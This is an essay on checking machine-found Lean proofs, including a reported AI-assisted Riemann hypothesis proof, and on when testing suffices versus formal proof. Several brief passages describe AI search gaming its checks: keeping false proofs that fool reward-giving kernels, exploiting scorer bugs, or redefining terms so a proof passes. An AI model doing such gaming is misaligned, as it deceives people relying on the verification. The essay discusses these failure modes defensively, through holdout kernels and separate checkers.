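- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- When objects are sorted into classes by some relation, related objects belong to the same class.
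- It is possible to choose a member of any collection that isn't empty.

Any other entry in the list of axioms needs an explanation. For example, an author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. The code would build without a warning, but the hypothesis would appear in the list.

Some extra axioms are there for good reasons. On 29 November 2026, Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann hypothesis proof to a wider family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly three declared external axioms. These stand for theorems that the authors cite from the literature instead of proving in Lean. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem. If an axiom is stronger than the theorem it stands for, Lean has checked only a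 conditional result.

### Rechecking the proof and comparing the theorem

Lean runs some of a project's own code while building it, and that code could interfere with a check run in the same process. Auditors therefore export the proof by writing every definition, theorem and proof object to a data file that contains no executable code. A separate program can then check the file.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes a command that does this inside a sandbox. Its strictest mode also checks the proof with four other kernels. Chris Bailey's nanoda is written in the programming language Rust, while Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean itself and closely follows the official C++ kernel. The other two, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own reliability.

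A tool called Comparator handles the last step of the audit, using two files. The first, the challenge, contains a theorem statement from a trusted source, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the second contains the claimed proof. Comparator checks that both files state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernels accept it.

Using Comparator is more reliable than comparing two theorems by eye. Suppose the challenge asks for a proof that a program's output is sorted. An author might change the definition of "sorted" so that every list qualifies. The theorem would look the same, but Comparator would detect that the two files define "sorted" differently.

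Comparator can't check whether the challenge itself is right, so if the trusted file contains the equation about "new steps − old steps", a proof of that equation will pass.

### When a kernel accepts a false proof

Kernels, like other programs, sometimes have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two serious kernel bugs within a week. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, so it didn't affect people who used Comparator.

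The second came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. From 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid and relied on a missing check in the kernel.

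de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that the developers issued a repair one hour after receiving a report of the fault. Comparator had not been enough to protect users this time, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes for the repaired version.

A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of a different fault from the kernel's, which nanoda's developer had only just repaired. According to de Moura, this shows that independent kernels still help, since the false proof needed two separate faults, but that people have to keep every kernel up to date.

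*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the proof-assistant blog Machine Logic, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The author knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted, and suggests that the backup checker may itself fail. Storing complete proof objects so that other programs can check them also takes a great deal of memory. Some proof assistants don't store proofs and instead rely on their programming language to ensure that only the kernel can create a theorem.

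The lack of recorded catches is a fair criticism, but the Collatz case is weak support for it because a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. If two unrelated kernels each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular accidental mistake, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. But an AI system rewarded whenever the kernels accept its work may find and keep a false proof that passes both, just as a search finds rare faults in an evaluator. It therefore makes sense to keep one up-to-date kernel out of the search, like a holdout, and use it only for the final check.

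Con-leche instead addresses the problem with a kernel that has been proved consistent, which means that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, who works for the organization that develops Lean. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking method, provided that the standard set theory it relies on is consistent. Con-leche is also fast enough for routine use, checking Lean's whole mathematics library, Mathlib, in about 100 seconds.

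Two weak points remain. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a fault in the kernel might in principle have let a wrong proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce a mistake. To guard against compiler mistakes, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two versions use different compilers, which are very unlikely to share the same fault.

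### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It had 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, called modules. For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

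The claim is short, even though the proof is large. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the project, identifies two files that contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 modules only support them.

The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib; Alpöge didn't write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if s is a complex number at which the zeta function is zero, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

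A reader can check the details. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, as it should. If they started at 1, the formula would miss −2, and the statement would be false. The statement makes an exception for 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof on the day of its release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed these results that evening:

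| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Build of all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Comparison of the Mathlib files with official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Official kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all |
| lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted all |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
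| con-leche, comparing the theorems with the challenge | All five match |
| Official kernel, on the full export | Still running |
| Comparator, complete run | Still running |

Comparing the Mathlib files matters because the statement uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. If someone had altered that definition, a proof might establish something much easier under the same name.

Some of the checks didn't succeed at first. Five modules reached lean4lean's step limit, and lean4lean accepted them once Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted everything.

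The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement. Dozens of people had built the code and obtained the same export file. Two separate tools, Comparator and con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib. Several kernels had accepted the exported proof, including con-leche, con-ron and others that outside developers had written in various programming languages.

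The joint statement also lists the official kernel among those that had checked the export. Sutherland's run of that check was still running on 22 November, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, so the communities were presumably relying on someone else's run. This matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately. ENTER.CO also reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the export exactly.

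Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Anthropic's coding tool to run the checks. This overlap could be a reason to doubt the result, but nanoda and lean4lean, which have other authors, also accepted the proof. Sutherland also published the files, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can repeat the main check without building the code.

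Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland also tested the theorem's meaning by checking whether it could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good way to test a definition, because if Mathlib's zeta function were subtly wrong, known consequences of the hypothesis would probably not follow from the theorem.

The same project proves a version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) points out that this doesn't automatically cover the broader classes that people sometimes include under the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis". Here, too, readers need the formal statement, not just the name, to know exactly what has been proved.

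### What the shorter proof added

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions that they had also produced with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* puts the more readable version at about 300,000 lines and the compact one at 76,000. Both prove the same theorems as the original.

Outsiders had already tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the main theorems didn't use. They could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never built successfully. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Sernau instead replaced defined terms with their full definitions, which turned the proof into one long argument. He then simplified it across the old file boundaries and divided it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

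Nobody had to trust this rewriting, because the kernels could check the result from scratch. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact version and none of his tools had found an error. Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

The main practical benefit of the compact version is that many more people can repeat the work. The original took 21 hours to build on a powerful cloud server, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already in place. A hidden fault in the parts that the new arguments replaced would also no longer matter. But both proofs use the same formal statement, the same library and mostly the same kernels, so the compact version adds no protection against a mistake in any of those.

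### Proofs written in ordinary prose

Most mathematics still consists of prose that experts read and judge. Experts reviewed OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit-distance problem in this way. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the answer is five of the six pairs, achieved by joining two equilateral triangles along a side.

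An expert reviewing a prose proof follows the argument and also notices whether the theorem is the intended one, whether the definitions are the usual ones, and whether someone has already proved the theorem. Lean's kernel checks none of these three things, but it catches small slips that an expert can easily miss in a long calculation. For example, −2x ≤ 6 implies x ≥ −3, but it is easy to write x ≤ −3 by mistake, and the kernel would always reject that step.

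OpenAI's October release contains both kinds of failure. Three of the papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. Among the theorems with Lean code, the recurring problem was that the code didn't state the main result. Lean code is therefore good evidence for the theorem it states, but readers still have to check which theorem that is.

The AutoOPT system puts each proof through two independent checks before a person confirms it. How much the second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose 100 proposed proofs are wrong and each check misses 10% of them. If the checks make unrelated mistakes, only one wrong proof should reach the person. If the second check misses half of the wrong proofs that the first one missed, five will. Two checks by the same language model may well miss the same errors, since both rely on the same training.

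The last person to review the proof should therefore do something the earlier checks haven't, such as testing the theorem on a small case or comparing it with the original problem. This is more useful than reading the same argument a third time.

### Searching a long list of open problems

A formal proof search can work through hundreds of problems without overloading reviewers. AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of 353 problems posed by Erdős (about 2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (about 9%).

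When a system solves so few problems, mistakes in the formal statements deserve special attention. A list of 1,000 open problems might include 20 whose formal statements contain a slip that makes them easy. If a system solves 2% of the correctly stated problems and 80% of the flawed ones, it will report about 36 solutions, 16 of them worthless. Flawed statements would then make up 2% of the list but more than 40% of the successes. The search cannot distinguish a flawed statement from an easy problem, so people need to reread the statement of every problem it solves.

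A kernel also can't determine whether a result is new. A problem stays on a list of open problems until somebody notices that it has been solved, and the solution may be in an old paper that uses different terms. A claim to have solved an open problem therefore requires a literature search as well as a valid proof. If the search turns up an earlier solution, the theorem is true and the Lean proof may still be useful, but credit for solving the problem belongs to whoever solved it first.

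## Deciding when testing is enough and when to demand a proof

Even when a machine can write and check a proof, someone has to decide whether it is worth having. Most software in daily use has no proof, and most of it works well enough. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about when a program should have one. Each of the main positions is right about some programs, so it helps to know which programs and failures each author had in mind.

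### Too many cases to test

The best-known argument for proof comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so it had to be right on all of them.

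Dijkstra concluded that people should look inside a mechanism and reason from its structure. This becomes more necessary as a program grows. If each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N. For 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that probability is about 37%.

A newsletter post, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that testing every possible input does prove a program correct, so Dijkstra's remark is too strong when the inputs are few enough to try. Faster hardware has also made it possible to try more of them. At a trillion multiplications a second, a modern machine could test all 2⁵⁴ pairs of 27-bit numbers in five hours. Testing all pairs of 64-bit numbers at that speed would still take about 10¹⁹ years, and a program that accepts lists of any length has infinitely many possible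 inputs. Tests can still estimate how often such a program fails, and a low failure rate is enough for many uses.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof doesn't produce confidence by itself. Mathematicians explain a new proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it, generalize it and use it in their own work. Through this process, people become more confident in the proof and correct its errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

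Proofs about programs get no such attention, because they are long and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the 20,000 lines, so the programmer would have to take the result on faith. Real programs also change constantly, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect a proof to still hold after a single line changed. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, rather than perfection.

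The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered them later that year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that they had made some excellent observations but had offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted. De Millo and Lipton haven't changed their minds. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) describes an online event where they defended the paper and the moderator agreed with them.

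Proof assistants weaken the argument made by De Millo and colleagues because a kernel checks the steps that nobody reads. Thousands of projects use the same kernel, so it gets the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never get. The dozens of people who rebuilt the Riemann hypothesis proof also took part in a social process, although none of them read all 17 million lines. After a program changes, a computer can recheck the proof and identify the steps that no longer work.

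One of their objections still holds. Somebody has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and no proof can establish that the specification matches the idea.

### Proofs about physical machines

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in his article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He argued that people can prove things conclusively about an algorithm because it is abstract, but can learn about a running program only from experience because it is a physical process. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. Barwise describes the argument and the angry response to it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

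Barwise, a logician, replied that this is true of all applied mathematics. A structural engineer proves things about a model of a bridge and needs separate evidence that the real bridge resembles the model. Barwise thought computers were a fairly easy case, because people understand well how programs control them and have good reason to trust the models.

Dijkstra had already suggested handling the gap by listing the properties of the machine that a proof relies on. One of his examples is a program that finds the remainder when a is divided by d. Its proof requires exact whole-number arithmetic from 0 to 2a, and an engineer can check separately whether a machine provides that.

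He had learned from his own mistake. His team once made a programming language treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. Programmers could then no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c, and the team soon reversed the decision.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's point counts only against people who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, still test the proof's assumptions, the configurations it doesn't cover, the system's speed, and its behaviour alongside other software. They also test the verified code to check that it does what they intended.

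### How software became reliable without proof

Tony Hoare, who helped found the field of program proof, asked in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) why the disasters predicted for unproved software hadn't happened. He estimated that professional programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet software errors explained only ten or so of the several thousand deaths that an analysis had linked to dependence on computers.

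Hoare attributed software's reliability without proof to careful reviews, severe tests, the repair of faults that customers found, and defensive design. Most people use a program in much the same few ways, so the errors that affect them show up early, while others can stay hidden almost indefinitely. Suppose users of a mature system find 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would not recur for 5,000 years. By Hoare's rough calculation, the system then contains about half a million such errors. Programmers who corrected 100 a year would need a thousand years to remove a fifth of them, so it is usually better to leave them alone.

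Hoare thought tests were valuable mainly because they reveal the quality of the methods and people behind the code. If a team's work passes severe tests the first time, the team is probably careful, and the code the tests didn't reach is probably good too. This reasoning doesn't fully apply to programs found by automated search, because a search keeps whatever passes, which makes a pass much weaker evidence about untested behaviour.

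Hoare saw a similar danger with human programmers, who may adapt a program to its tests when a deadline is close. He suggested designing far more tests than anyone has time to run and choosing some at random at the last minute. The same precaution works for an algorithm search.

In *Needed* (1993), the operations researcher John Hooker made a more ambitious case for experiments. He complained that worst-case theorems describe inputs that seldom occur, while average-case theorems usually assume random inputs that don't resemble real ones. He wanted an experimental science of algorithms, in which researchers would vary the features of a problem, propose a theory of how those features affect an algorithm, and test the theory's predictions.

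The main objection to testing an algorithm, as Hooker himself put it, is that it seems like using a protractor to verify a theorem about angles, because the algorithm's behaviour follows from its definition. Hooker answered that geologists explain the shapes of the continents with the theory of drifting plates, not by solving equations for every atom in the Earth. Even if they could deduce the shapes from such equations, they would not understand them.

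A more serious limitation is that Hoare's and Hooker's arguments both work best when nobody is looking for bad inputs. An attacker who knows how to trigger an error can cause it at any time, even if it would occur by chance only once in 5,000 years.

### Evidence that is almost certain

Some tests, such as Freivalds' check of a matrix product and Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, have a proved limit on their chance of being wrong. Rabin's test uses the fact that if N is an odd prime and a is any whole number from 1 to N − 1, then a^((N−1)/2) leaves a remainder of 1 or N − 1 when divided by N.

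To test whether 91 is prime, Rabin's test picks a number a from 1 to 90, raises it to the power 45, and divides by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 90. Taking a = 2 leaves 57, so 91 isn't prime (it is 7 × 13). But a = 10 leaves 90, so trying only 10 would have missed this, as would 18 of the 90 possible choices in all. The full test has further conditions for some numbers, and for any odd number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the choices fail to reveal it. With 20 random choices, the chance of missing it is less than one in a trillion.

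De Millo and colleagues described a school of thought that welcomed such evidence. Its members reasoned that since a very long proof is only probably correct, mathematicians might as well accept a stated probability of error. The philosopher Don Fallis defended a version of this view in "The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof" (1997). He argued that mathematicians have no reason related to knowledge or truth to reject a randomized test with a tiny error rate while accepting long proofs that may well contain mistakes.

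Kenny Easwaran replied in "Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability" (2009) that a proof is transferable if the text alone can convince an expert who reads it. A report of a randomized test isn't transferable, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random.

For example, someone could pick 15 of the 18 misleading values of a for 91 and truthfully report that 91 passed the test with all of them. If the values had been chosen at random, the chance of this would have been about 3 in 100 billion, but a reader couldn't tell from the report how the author chose them. The reader can check 91 by finding its factors, but that may be impossible for a number with 600 digits. The reader could run the test again with new random values, but the evidence would then come from the new test and not from the report.

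The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its readers depend on computers, as they do with a randomized test. Alpöge says it would be far too long for any human to check on paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading it would take more than 16 years.

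However, the proof doesn't depend on any choice that its author could have rigged. The files contain the whole argument, and every correct checker should give the same result on them. Reading the files can't convince an expert, but running a checker on them can, without any need to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. This makes it much more like an ordinary proof than like a randomized test. Doubts remain about the hardware, the kernels and the formal statement, but other people can examine all three.

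When a company reports a search result as an average score on private test instances, readers have to trust its account of how it chose those instances, whereas they can check a published construction themselves.

### The simplex method and TimSort

People often use an algorithm long before anyone proves much about it. De Millo and colleagues mention Reverse Cuthill–McKee, a method of rearranging large tables of numbers. For years programmers preferred it to an older version because it did better in tests, and the proof that it was better came later. Two more famous cases seem to support opposite conclusions about whether it is wise to use an algorithm before there is a proof.

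George Dantzig invented the simplex method for linear programs in 1947. The constraints in a linear program enclose a region with many corners, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the result until it can't do better. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty found problems with n variables on which a standard version visits all 2ⁿ corners. For n = 50, that is more than 10¹⁵. Industry kept using the method because on practical problems the number of steps was usually a small multiple of the number of constraints.

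Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2001 with smoothed analysis, in which an opponent chooses the worst possible problem and small random errors are then added to its numbers. They proved that the average number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem, although it grows as the errors shrink. Real data contains errors of this kind, which destroy the precise coincidences that the bad cases depend on.

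Suppose an algorithm takes a million steps if its input is within 0.000001 of 0.5, and ten steps otherwise. Its worst case is a million steps. Now add a random error between −0.05 and 0.05 to whatever input the opponent chooses. The chance of landing in the bad range, which is 0.000002 wide, is at most 0.00002. The bad range therefore adds at most 20 steps to the average, which comes to at most about 30.

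Spielman and Teng's theorem covers one version of the simplex method, not the one commercial solvers normally use. It is still a good answer to Hooker's complaint about unrealistic random inputs, since only the errors in the input have to be random.

Tim Peters wrote the sorting method TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. TimSort finds stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. Runs waiting to be merged go on a stack. The program is supposed to keep merging until every run on the stack is longer than the two above it combined. The lengths then grow so fast from top to bottom that a small, fixed amount of memory is enough to record them all.

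In 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that Java's version never crashes, and the attempt exposed a fault. The program checked its rule only near the top of the stack. Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives:

1. The run of 25 is shorter than 20 + 30, so the program merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30.
2. The program checks the top three runs, finds that 80 is more than 45 + 30, and stops.
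3. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the rule no longer holds further down.

On a specially built list of about 67 million items, enough of these violations accumulate to overflow the stack and crash the program. De Gouw and colleagues corrected the rule and proved that the corrected version doesn't have this fault. Java's developers enlarged the stack instead. In 2018 another group, working on a proof of TimSort's speed, found that the Java version could still fail.

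The simplex method had no proof that it was fast, but there was less doubt about its answers, because a user can check each one with the multipliers that prove it optimal. A run that takes too long is also obvious. TimSort lacked a proof that it would finish at all. Even so, billions of devices used it with little apparent harm, because the lists that make it fail almost never arise by chance. Anyone who sorts lists submitted by strangers has more reason to worry, since a stranger could submit such a list on purpose.

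### What a run of successes is worth

When no one is choosing inputs to make a program fail, random tests can put an upper bound on its failure rate. A program that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a program passes all n tests, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

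| Tests passed | Upper limit on failure rate | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 second |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 17 minutes |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 35 days |

Three billion tests are feasible for a sorting program, but if each test is a one-hour run of a control system, three billion would take about 340,000 years on one machine.

The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. The tests must come from real use, or from a distribution that matches it, and someone must be able to recognize a failure. If the tests reveal one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. If a programmer then repairs the fault, the count of tests should restart from zero, because the repaired program is a new one.

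Tests that the search used to choose the program don't count. Suppose a search runs 1,000 programs on 1,000 tests each, and every program fails on 0.3% of inputs. About 50 of the programs will pass all their tests, and the limit in the first row of the table would appear to apply to any of them.

It is also risky to assume that a program will work on inputs similar to the tested ones. Paulson observes that a good driver can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill. A computer, by contrast, can be like a car that runs well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow under it.

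### A decision procedure

Five questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Can a program cheaply check each answer? If so, check every answer, and the algorithm itself needs no proof of correctness.
2. Could anyone gain by making the program fail? If so, a failure rate measured on random inputs offers little protection.
3. How much would an undetected failure cost, and how many could the user accept? Turn this into a failure rate and use the 3/n rule to see whether enough tests are possible.
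4. Is there a safe fallback, and would the system know when to use it?
5. What would a proof cost, and would it cover the property that matters?

As an example of the third question, suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and can accept one wrong answer a month. That is a failure rate of about one in 300 million, and checking that a program meets it takes about 900 million tests without a failure, or 90 days of real traffic. If the service can run the new program alongside the old one for three months and compare their answers, testing may be enough.

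The answer to the fifth question is changing quickly. Lehre notes that rigorously proving non-trivial statements now takes significantly less time and money, and the consensus protocol A-GREEMENT cost only about $200 to design, program and prove. Suppose a fault that would cost $100,000 has a 1% chance of appearing during a program's lifetime. The expected loss is $1,000, so a proof that rules out the fault is worth buying for $200 but not for $50,000.

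Here is how the questions apply to three products of a search:

| | Record construction | Data-centre scheduling rule | Cryptographic routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A retraction | Wasted capacity or delayed jobs | Stolen keys or messages |
| Hostile inputs | None after publication | Possible if customers choose the jobs | Expected |
| Checkable answers | Yes, completely | Partly | Often not |
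| Safe fallback | The previous record | The old rule | None after a leak |
| Cost of proof | Very low, since the check is the proof | High for performance, low for basic safety | Moderate and falling |
| Decision | Check the object exactly | Test in real use, with safeguards | Require a proof, and test as well |

For a record construction, such as a new cap set or circle packing, an exact check is enough, and nobody needs to analyse the program that found it. Effectively the only risk is that the search has exploited a bug in its scorer, so the checker should be separate code. A broader claim, such as that the construction is the best possible, still needs a proof.

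For a data-centre scheduling rule, the important claim is that it saves resources on the jobs that actually arrive. A proof would need a mathematical description of those jobs, and one simple enough for a proof would probably be wrong. Measuring the rule in use, as Google did when it reported its 0.7% gain, is more informative.

Other requirements are simple enough to enforce on every job. If a machine has 64 gigabytes of memory and 50 are in use, a few lines of code can block a 20-gigabyte job from that machine, whatever the rule recommends. This check doesn't catch a job that the rule never schedules, so the operator also needs a time limit after which the old rule takes over.

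Hoare describes the same approach in telephone exchanges, where programs regularly checked the system's records and reset any that looked suspicious. These checks increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. An occasional lost record didn't matter much in a telephone exchange, but Hoare warned against using the method for air traffic control.

Suppose a search finds a faster way to multiply the very large numbers used in encryption, but the new routine gets one pair in 2⁶⁴ wrong. Random testing at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years on average to find a failure. An attacker who studies the code might work out such a pair in an afternoon and use the wrong answer to learn part of a secret key. No fallback would help then, because a stolen key can't be made secret again.

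This is the strongest case for proving that the routine gives the right answer on every input. Tests are still needed for anything the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the running time reveals anything about the key.

A randomized test can be good enough even in cryptography, if the limit on its chance of error holds for every input. Encryption software routinely uses Rabin's test to find the large primes in its keys. But the software must choose the test's bases unpredictably. If it always used the same few, an attacker could construct a composite number that passes.

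Many programs combine different kinds of parts, so some parts may need a proof while testing is enough for others. Hoare recommended saving proof for the most critical parts, such as those that coordinate simultaneous processes or recover from failures. Errors there may depend on rare coincidences of timing and can escape tests for years before causing a very expensive failure.

### Understanding as a separate aim

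A program can be reliable, and even proved correct, without anyone understanding why it works. De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin's view that a good proof "makes us wiser". Many machine-checked proofs don't meet this standard. That hardly matters for a cryptographic routine, but it matters a great deal to mathematicians, because the ideas in a proof often help with the next problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle whether the hypothesis is true, but people would have to extract its ideas before they could use them elsewhere.

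Tests have a similar limitation. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) objects that competitions between algorithms show which one is faster but not why. He preferred controlled experiments that test an explanation. For example, tabu search keeps a list of recent moves and does not undo them. Hooker had proposed picturing the possible solutions as a landscape in which lower points are better, and he hypothesized that tabu search does well when the valleys contain many solutions but have short paths out. Each visit to a valley would then rule out many solutions with little effort. Experiments can disprove this hypothesis, and if it survives them, it can suggest which new problems the method suits.

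Romera-Paredes and colleagues had suggested that their search could provide this sort of insight because the programs it produces are readable. Herrmann and Pallez set a stricter standard. They consider an idea scientifically interesting if it explains why a method works, can be communicated without the code, and can guide the design of new methods. They found 744 papers that cited the FunSearch study by October 2025. Of these, 91 mentioned bin packing, but they found none that built on the study's packing rules.

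Once they understood how one of the rules works, they could explain why it needs long lists and write a simpler rule that adapts to other item sizes. The benchmark scores alone weren't enough for either step. A team can check its understanding of a program by writing down how it should behave on a new kind of input before running it. If the prediction is wrong, the program may still be useful, but the team doesn't yet know why it works.
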